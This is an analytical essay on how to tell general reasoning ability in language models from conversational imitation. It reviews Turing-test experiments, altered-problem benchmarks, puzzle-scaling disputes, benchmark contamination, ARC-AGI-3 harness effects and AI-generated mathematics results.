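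The role can also hide what a model can do, since a model playing an ignorant character should give wrong answers. Robert Kralisch, an AI safety researcher interviewed by Petillo, says the quality of a model's answers can change when the user says please and thank you, and that nobody has a reliable way to get its best performance. One failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

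### Where talk and performance come apart

Suppose someone asks a chat simulator for 4,729 × 6,183. It could have picked up from other multiplications that the answer should have eight digits, start with 29 and end in 7. It might then give a plausible but wrong answer, such as 29,318,467, when the right one is 29,239,407. A system that can't multiply can still imitate a person who sometimes makes such mistakes, but to imitate a person who gets these problems right every time, it has to get them right too.

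The same applies to any hard question with a checkable answer. A test can tell the two kinds of system apart only if a reply that merely sounds right will usually be wrong. Bayes' rule makes this more exact:

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid C)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(C)}$$

Here $G$ is the hypothesis that the system has general ability, $C$ is the hypothesis that it is a chat simulator, and $E$ is the test result. Suppose both start out equally likely. If a generally able system would get through a friendly chat 95 per cent of the time and a chat simulator 90 per cent, a pass barely changes the odds, to 1.06 to 1. On a hard new problem, the chances might be 60 per cent and 1 per cent, and then a pass changes the odds to 60 to 1. A failure on that problem changes them to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the chat simulator, which is much less decisive. (The figures are invented.)

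### Why conversation isn't enough

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game in five-minute rounds, in which each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time. The judges and human witnesses were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some of the language models received only background information about the game and a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, served as a check on whether the judges were paying attention.

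The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gives these results for 1,023 games:

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimal instruction | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 with the minimal instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
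| GPT-4o with the minimal instruction | 21% |

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, whereas random guessing would have split their choices evenly. They weren't simply guessing, since they correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in just over three quarters of games. Some of the judges ELIZA fooled thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

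GPT-4.5 had the same weights when it scored 73 per cent with the persona and 36 per cent without it. The persona didn't teach it any mathematics or logic, so the difference must come from how it presented itself. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that passes has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. That is a good argument that the model is very skilled at social imitation, but it doesn't show what else the model can do.

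The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the human witness didn't know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes like a human would, which had also worked in the Loebner competition.

More time didn't help the judges. In another 396 games of 15 minutes each, they took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, even though the Finnish researchers had expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, judges who can identify the machine about two thirds of the time could have produced this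 result, so it is weaker evidence than the American study.

Machine dialogue may differ from human dialogue even when people can't tell them apart. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a test in which language models read pairs of dialogues and pick the one between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78 per cent of the time, and long reasoning barely improved its score. But a telltale style wouldn't show that the speaker can't think.

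Passing Turing's game in this form is therefore poor evidence for either side. Of Rapaport's three incompatible claims, the experiment supports the claim that current models pass, and the judges' questions give a reason to doubt the claim that whatever passes can think. A judge could still use the conversation to set hard problems, as Turing imagined, and the result would then depend on those problems.

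### The same problem with different details

One way to design such problems is to change the names and numbers in familiar ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with 100 problems from a standard set of school mathematics questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

GSM-Symbolic tested language models on grade-school math problems with added remarks that had no effect on the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days, and mentions that five of the last day's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. On problems with such remarks, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by more than 65 for a small Microsoft model.

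The best objection is that a remark in a school problem is usually there for a reason, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis don't count. Children make similar mistakes. When researchers in a 1979 French study told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age, 76 worked out a number. Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human scores on their altered problems, so we can't tell how much of the drop in the models' scores people would also show.

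In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made a more demanding test by slightly editing 279 competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Compared with the original problems, accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model Google offered in early 2025, and by 16.5 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Some models applied the familiar method anyway, as a chat simulator would. But some of the new problems were also harder in themselves, which could explain part of the drop. Huang and colleagues partly dealt with this by making a second set of edits that left the method intact, and accuracy fell much less on those problems.

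Researchers can also change a rule and state the new one in the question. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 = 100, because each column carries at nine instead of ten. The letter puzzles that Mitchell and Lewis gave to GPT models similarly reorder the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly for other reasons. When they let GPT-4 write and run a program to count, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. An altered problem may therefore test a second ability by accident, so researchers need to measure that ability separately.

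### Correct answers that are unlikely as text

A chat simulator should do worst when the right answer is something people rarely write. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the message is an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages with likely wording, but only 13 per cent of those with unlikely wording.

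This shows that GPT-4 relied partly on what usually comes next. People do this too, which is why they overlook misprints in their own writing. Using expectations to fill in what one can't quite make out is often sensible, and it doesn't rule out also having a method.

When McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview in late 2024, it got 92 per cent of the likely messages right and 47 per cent of the unlikely ones. The second score was more than triple GPT-4's, which is hard to explain if o1-preview only reproduced familiar text. But it still did much better on likely messages.

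Vo and colleagues tried the same idea with pictures in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They asked models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs on a dog with five legs or the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with four. Across several kinds of altered picture, the models averaged about 17 per cent correct, and around three quarters of their wrong answers were the normal number. Poor vision may explain part of this, since a person who couldn't see the dog clearly would also guess four. To separate poor vision from reliance on the expected number, researchers would need to check that the models can count equally small details in pictures where they have no expectation.

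### Longer versions of a puzzle

Another method is to keep the rules of a puzzle the same and make it longer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a well-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes

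$$2^n-1$$

moves, so three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023.

The reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the Tower of Hanoi well with few discs but failed almost completely at around ten. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference. Claude could produce about 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but it went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this might be because longer river crossings are rare on the web, an explanation that fits the idea of a chat simulator.

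Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution, because the boat held only three, yet the models received zero for not solving them. He also argued that some of the taller towers take more text to solve than the models could produce. When he asked instead for a program that prints the solution, the models he tried could write one for 15 discs.

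The first objection is decisive for those river crossings, but the second explains only some of the tower results. At ten tokens a move, a ten-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. A solution would exceed that limit at about 13 discs, or a little earlier if the model worked through the moves before writing them out. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks that a chat simulator could reproduce.

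A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time will finish a seven-disc tower, which takes 127 moves, 53 per cent of the time. It will finish a ten-disc tower, which takes 1,023 moves, 0.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse, although it was equally good at every move. Most people would also make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves without any discs. The Apple study had no human scores for comparison.

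Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river crossings that had a solution, the models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages, so output limits weren't the whole explanation.

Meyerson and colleagues then had a system complete a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave a small model a rule for choosing moves, asked it for one move at a time, and took a vote among several attempts at each move. The model could clearly follow the rule, but the software around it, called the harness, kept track of the puzzle and set the number of attempts. The result is therefore evidence about the model and harness together. It also shows that a model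 can be able to do every step and still fail at a long tower.

### Defining a concept and using it

A chat simulator should be very good at definitions, because textbooks and websites repeat them constantly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94 per cent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They failed about 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing examples, and about 28 per cent of the time when recognising them, where random guessing would fail half the time.

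In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. This is odd because most people who know that two words don't rhyme won't use them as a rhyme.

The best reply is that people often know a definition without being able to use it. Many students can state what a confounding variable is and still miss one in a study. Rapaport similarly argues that a machine that passes medical school exams may not give good medical advice. To show that the models' gap is unusual, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly.

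All seven models showed the gap, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them. A model can also do a task correctly but explain it wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly but described a method it hadn't used. Scoring what a model does with a concept is therefore safer than scoring what it writes about it.

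### What spoils a test

Even a well-designed test stops working if its questions or answers are in the training data, a problem known as contamination. A generally able system and a chat simulator will then both do well, so a high score does little to distinguish them. In 2023, Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact option 57 per cent of the time on one popular benchmark. Even if a model can work out the right answer, it's hard to see how it could produce the exact wording of a wrong one without having seen it. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

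SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, became a standard measure of coding ability. Developers reported scores near 80 per cent for the leading systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its researchers had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

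Those flaws affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and a model could exceed that only by knowing what the faulty tests required. The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out problems that were causing trouble.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are much less likely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith treat the contrast as striking evidence against the models, but they acknowledge that the new tasks were deliberately longer and harder. We therefore can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from contamination. Measuring that would require old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

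Developers can also tune a system to a test without seeing the questions. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. In one case, Meta had tested 27 versions. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score among them will, by chance, be about two standard errors too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such votes measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, which gives them the same weakness as Turing's game.

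Flawed tests can also underestimate a model. The impossible river-crossing puzzles and the coding tests that rejected working code both made models look worse than they were.

### People on the same questions

The subject matter of a problem can change people's answers, as wording did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. In a 1982 study by Griggs and Cox, none of the participants chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but 73 per cent did when a rule with the same logical structure required beer drinkers to be over 19.

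Some psychologists think familiarity explains much of this result, but nobody infers that people lack general intelligence. The fair comparison is between the model's loss and the human loss on the same pair of problems:

$$\text{excess loss}=(M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}})-(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}})$$

Here $M$ and $H$ are the model's and people's scores on the original and altered versions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model drops from 95 to 80 per cent. If people drop from 90 to 78, the model's excess loss is three percentage points. If people stay at 90, it is 15. Mitchell and Lewis's letter puzzles allow this comparison because people took them too. The model and people must also be tested under the same conditions, so if the model can run programs, people should be able to use a computer.

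### A test that could go either way

A good test has to make predictions that could turn out wrong for both hypotheses. For the four designs, they would be:

| Change to the problem | A chat simulator should | A generally able system should |
|---|---|---|
| New details or a new rule | Often follow the old pattern | Lose no more accuracy than people do |
| A right answer that is unlikely as text | Drift towards the likely answer | Be misled no more than people are |
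| More steps of the same kind | Fail suddenly beyond familiar lengths | Get worse at the rate its errors per step predict |
| Using a concept after defining it | Define it well and use it badly | Use it about as well as people who can define it |

The researchers should write the problems after the models' training ends and keep them private. The kinds of problem should also be new to the developers, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. Independent solvers should confirm that each problem has an answer and that the scoring accepts every correct one. The researchers should fix the harness and the number of attempts in advance, and publish all the results. They should try several prompts, chosen on separate practice problems, because a prompt that gives the model a badly chosen role can hide an ability.

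The test also needs enough problems. If a model gets 80 per cent of 200 problems right, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a three-point loss but not a 15-point one.

A model that solved most of the altered problems in many different subjects, with no more excess loss than chance would produce, would be strong evidence against the chat simulator hypothesis. Large excess losses across those subjects, with wrong answers that repeatedly matched the familiar one, would be strong evidence against general ability, provided that the model could read the questions and had enough room to answer. If it passed in mathematics and coding but failed elsewhere, both hypotheses would be wrong, and the model would have real abilities in a limited range. If it passed only with a harness that broke each problem into steps, the result would show what the model and harness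 can do together, and the next experiment should test whether the model can break up the problems itself.

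## How do current systems do on problems they have not seen?

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material missing from their training, and propose testing them on problems that their developers have never had. In 2026, researchers ran two kinds of test that come close to this. They had models play games whose rules the models had to discover, and gave them mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

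### Puzzles and games without instructions

In Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid shows green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black squares enclosed by green are yellow, and outlines with a gap are unchanged. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024, when a competition winner reached 55.5 per cent. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent.

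By then developers had had years to study the published puzzles and generate thousands more like them, so a high score no longer showed much about how a model handles something new. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player gets one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as moving, clicking on a square or undoing the last action. Nobody tells the player what the shapes stand for, what the actions do or how to finish a level.

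One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player might start by pressing a direction to see which shape moves. It then has to learn the maze, find out what happens when it meets a guard, and learn to predict how the patrols move. Later levels of these games keep the old rules and add new ones.

The scoring rewards quick learning. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness for these games, explains that an unfinished level earns nothing. A finished level earns full credit if the player matches the human baseline for number of actions, slightly more if the player uses fewer, and less if the player uses more. Later levels count for more, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a model finished 60 per cent of the games. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The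 baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a typical person would probably score below 100 per cent.

At the release of ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness.

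### What the harness adds

In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes, and it carries those notes through the game. The second one, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

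| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the bottom row. With reasoning off and the adapter on, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Since there was no reasoning to preserve, most of the benefit in that row presumably came from the record of earlier turns.

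The article's title still goes too far. The adapter preserves what the model has already seen and worked out. It doesn't contain the rules of any game or break a game into steps, unlike the software that helped a small model finish a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, so the ability to discover the rules must be in the model. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled Sol's score. Tripling 7.8 would give only about 23 per cent, so the same kind of memory helps a better model much more.

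ARC Prize's human testers didn't have to rebuild their understanding of a game from notes after every few moves, so in that respect the adapter is the fairer comparison with people. But choosing what to write down is also a useful ability, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra can't yet do reliably.

Astra's notes show that it was keeping track of the games. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. Astra writes out part of its record, so researchers can read that part without the probes they needed to find a record of the board inside the Othello network.

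### Search and practice

A program can get through such games without understanding them if it is allowed enough actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used this approach on an early version of the benchmark with six games. The organisers ranked entries by levels finished and counted actions only to break ties. A run could take ten steps a second for eight hours across three games, or 96,000 steps per game.

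Astra can't have relied on trial and error of this kind, because with the adapter and maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Thinking doesn't use up actions, however, so Astra could try out moves in its reasoning before making them. ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar in a separate harness that let it run programs. For tu93, Astra wrote one program to find routes through the maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such a search is useful only after the player has worked out the rules, which Astra had to do from only a few observations.

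Practice may explain part of the rise from 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, and developers can invent others with hidden rules and use them for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check how much of this OpenAI did. A model trained this way would learn to try each action once, watch what changes and expect a new obstacle on the next level. It would still have to discover the rules of an unpublished game, but its developers would have prepared it for this kind of game, so its score would be weaker evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition.

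The games are also far simpler than most of life. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize gives this as its reason for not claiming that Astra is AGI, though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another criticism, that the record scores depend on heavy prompt tuning. This doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter as adding general memory features but no advice about the games.

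### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for Astra.

This is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well a model does on problems it hasn't seen. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so outsiders can't easily rule out overlap with Astra's training. The problems also have answers that a program can check, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer without a sound argument.

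First Proof, a test by research mathematicians, avoids both difficulties. It uses questions whose answers hadn't been published, and experts grade the full proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, *Nature*, June 2026) reported that the best system scored six out of ten. That is below what top mathematicians can do but far above what a system could achieve by repeating published proofs. Astra came out after this test.

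### Problems that were still open

A model can't have been trained on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In 2026, Bloom and Epoch AI made a benchmark from 68 of 652 open problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A solution to any of the 68 had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it.

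The benchmark states each problem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove the statement. It has no internet access, but it can run programs and consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given. An argument that only looks convincing would fail, so the test is very hard for a chat simulator to pass.

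Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on the 68 problems, and Astra solved two (3 per cent). Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, counting all sources. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month, outside the benchmark's rules. The latest published training cut-off for any model Epoch tested was June 2026, before the first of the solutions appeared.

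In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The database listed the problems as open, but Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. GPT-5 was very useful as a search engine in this case, but the episode was no evidence that it could do new mathematics.

### The October manuscripts

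On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, says that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Most of them therefore didn't require the elaborate harness or many agents that OpenAI had needed for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

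*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems, and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company didn't disclose how many problems its model had failed to solve. The October release gives an approximate total but doesn't list the failures, so nobody can tell what kinds of problem the model fails to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself. If so, the 6 per cent success rate is hard to compare with a rate on problems that a person picked in advance.

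About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Human readers have to check the others, which number over 200, and few people have had time to read them.

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. The check is much easier for some results than for others. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and under the Riemann hypothesis they all have real part ½. The model's claimed proof would show that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none would lie below 1/8 either, which would rule out a quarter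 of the strip. Previously, nobody had excluded more than a thin region that keeps narrowing farther up the strip.

As a result, the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly

$$x^{7/8}$$

whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give roughly $x^{1/2}$. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. The new bound allows an error of around $10^{21}$, and the Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to around $10^{12}$. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it, and report that someone outside the company has rerun the check.

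The proof was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and probably took much more computing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people also edited the text to make it more readable. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what the model does with one prompt, but it is strong evidence that an AI system can find a major result that wasn't in its training data.

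The unchecked results deserve less confidence. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. A claimed answer to a famous problem about equations with fractional solutions could fail in the same way, because it depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same collection.

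Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports varied assessments from mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the day of the release began a new era for mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

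These judgements can all be right, because a proof can be correct even if it is badly written or answers a question that nobody cares about.

A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it comes with. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found such a difference in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem but by a different argument from the paper's, so a reader can't use the code to check the written proof. The same article describes OpenAI's claim of 26 October that its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, so the claim adds nothing to the evidence until others can read the proof.

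### Training only on the past

Open problems test whether a model can find something nobody knows yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a known answer. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on old text. Their Ranke-4B models, announced in late 2025, have four billion weights, and their training text stops at dates between 1913 and 1946. The researchers wanted historians to be able to question a model whose training text contains nothing about later events. No model of this kind seems to have produced a major theory from after its cut-off, but this is very weak evidence about larger models, because the Ranke models learned from 80 billion tokens, a small fraction of what today's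 leading systems train on.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. Scanned copies of old books often include modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. If researchers use a current model to write examples for chat tuning, those examples may contain modern ideas. A prompt can also give away most of a discovery, as when someone asks a model trained on text up to 1911 whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time.

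The Erdős problems avoid most of these leaks, because the solutions didn't exist when developers collected the training text and the person writing the prompt doesn't know them. But most of the recent successes solve a problem that somebody had already stated precisely. Researchers could still use a historical model to test whether a system can decide what the problem is, as Einstein had to.

### Research, memory and long arguments

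Ordinary research also includes choosing the problem and judging the result. Kirgis and colleagues studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

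There are only two cases, authors may prefer their own approach to a question, and both models are older than Astra. Still, we would expect this result if these systems do best where they can check their own progress. An agent gets a clear signal when its program crashes or Lean rejects its proof, but no program can test as clearly whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

If OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, as the mathematicians suspect, that would be evidence for the opposite conclusion. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, because these were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

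Current systems also don't retain what they learn from experience. Astra got better at a game while playing it because the harness kept a record of its earlier turns. Without that record, it would start the game as a beginner the next time, whereas a person who had mastered tu93 would remember at least some of it. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that Astra, like GPT-5, depends on outside software for lasting memory.

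Long arguments remain unreliable without a checker. The model behind the October manuscripts can write proofs of more than a hundred pages, but a sign error undermined three of them, and neither the model nor OpenAI detected it before publication. A human mathematician can make the same kind of mistake, but one who published hundreds of papers on the same day would have had no time to check them.

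### Overlap, recombination or general ability

Hidden overlap with the training data fully explains GPT-5's Erdős solutions of 2025. It may also explain part of the rise on FrontierMath and on the early grid puzzles. It can't explain how models have since solved problems from Epoch's set with Lean proofs, because nobody had solved those problems before. It is also a weak explanation for the results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, unless the games were less private than ARC Prize believes. A model may well have practised on similar games, but it carries over a way of finding rules from them, and Landgrebe and Smith's prediction doesn't allow for that.

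Perhaps these systems instead combine known methods and search through many possibilities. That fits much of the mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta proof's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A success rate of 6 per cent is also what one might expect from a system that tries many combinations and keeps those that work.

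Search is a good explanation for the counterexamples, because a single one is enough to refute a general claim, but they make up only 21 per cent of the October results. It explains Astra's small number of actions in the games least well, since there is nothing to search through until the player has inferred some rules. "Recombination" is too broad an explanation, because every proof combines earlier ideas, including the proofs that made human mathematicians famous. The zeta result goes well beyond what the chess model achieved by pooling weak players' moves, whether or not one calls it recombination.

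General ability would explain why systems trained in much the same way can both discover the rules of strange games and prove theorems across most of mathematics. But Astra played the games and an unreleased model wrote the October manuscripts, so nobody has shown that a single system can do both. General ability also doesn't easily explain the rejected research papers, because a person who could learn new games faster than most people and prove hard theorems would normally be able to tell whether a research project was worth doing. Astra's failure on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems is much weaker evidence against general ability, because every mathematician who had tried those problems had failed too.

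The results best fit a broad ability to infer rules and combine methods, which is strongest where the system can check its own work. Landgrebe and Smith wrongly predicted that machines couldn't handle what was missing from their training. They could still be right about situations with no fixed rules and no clear measure of success, which neither the games nor the theorems test.
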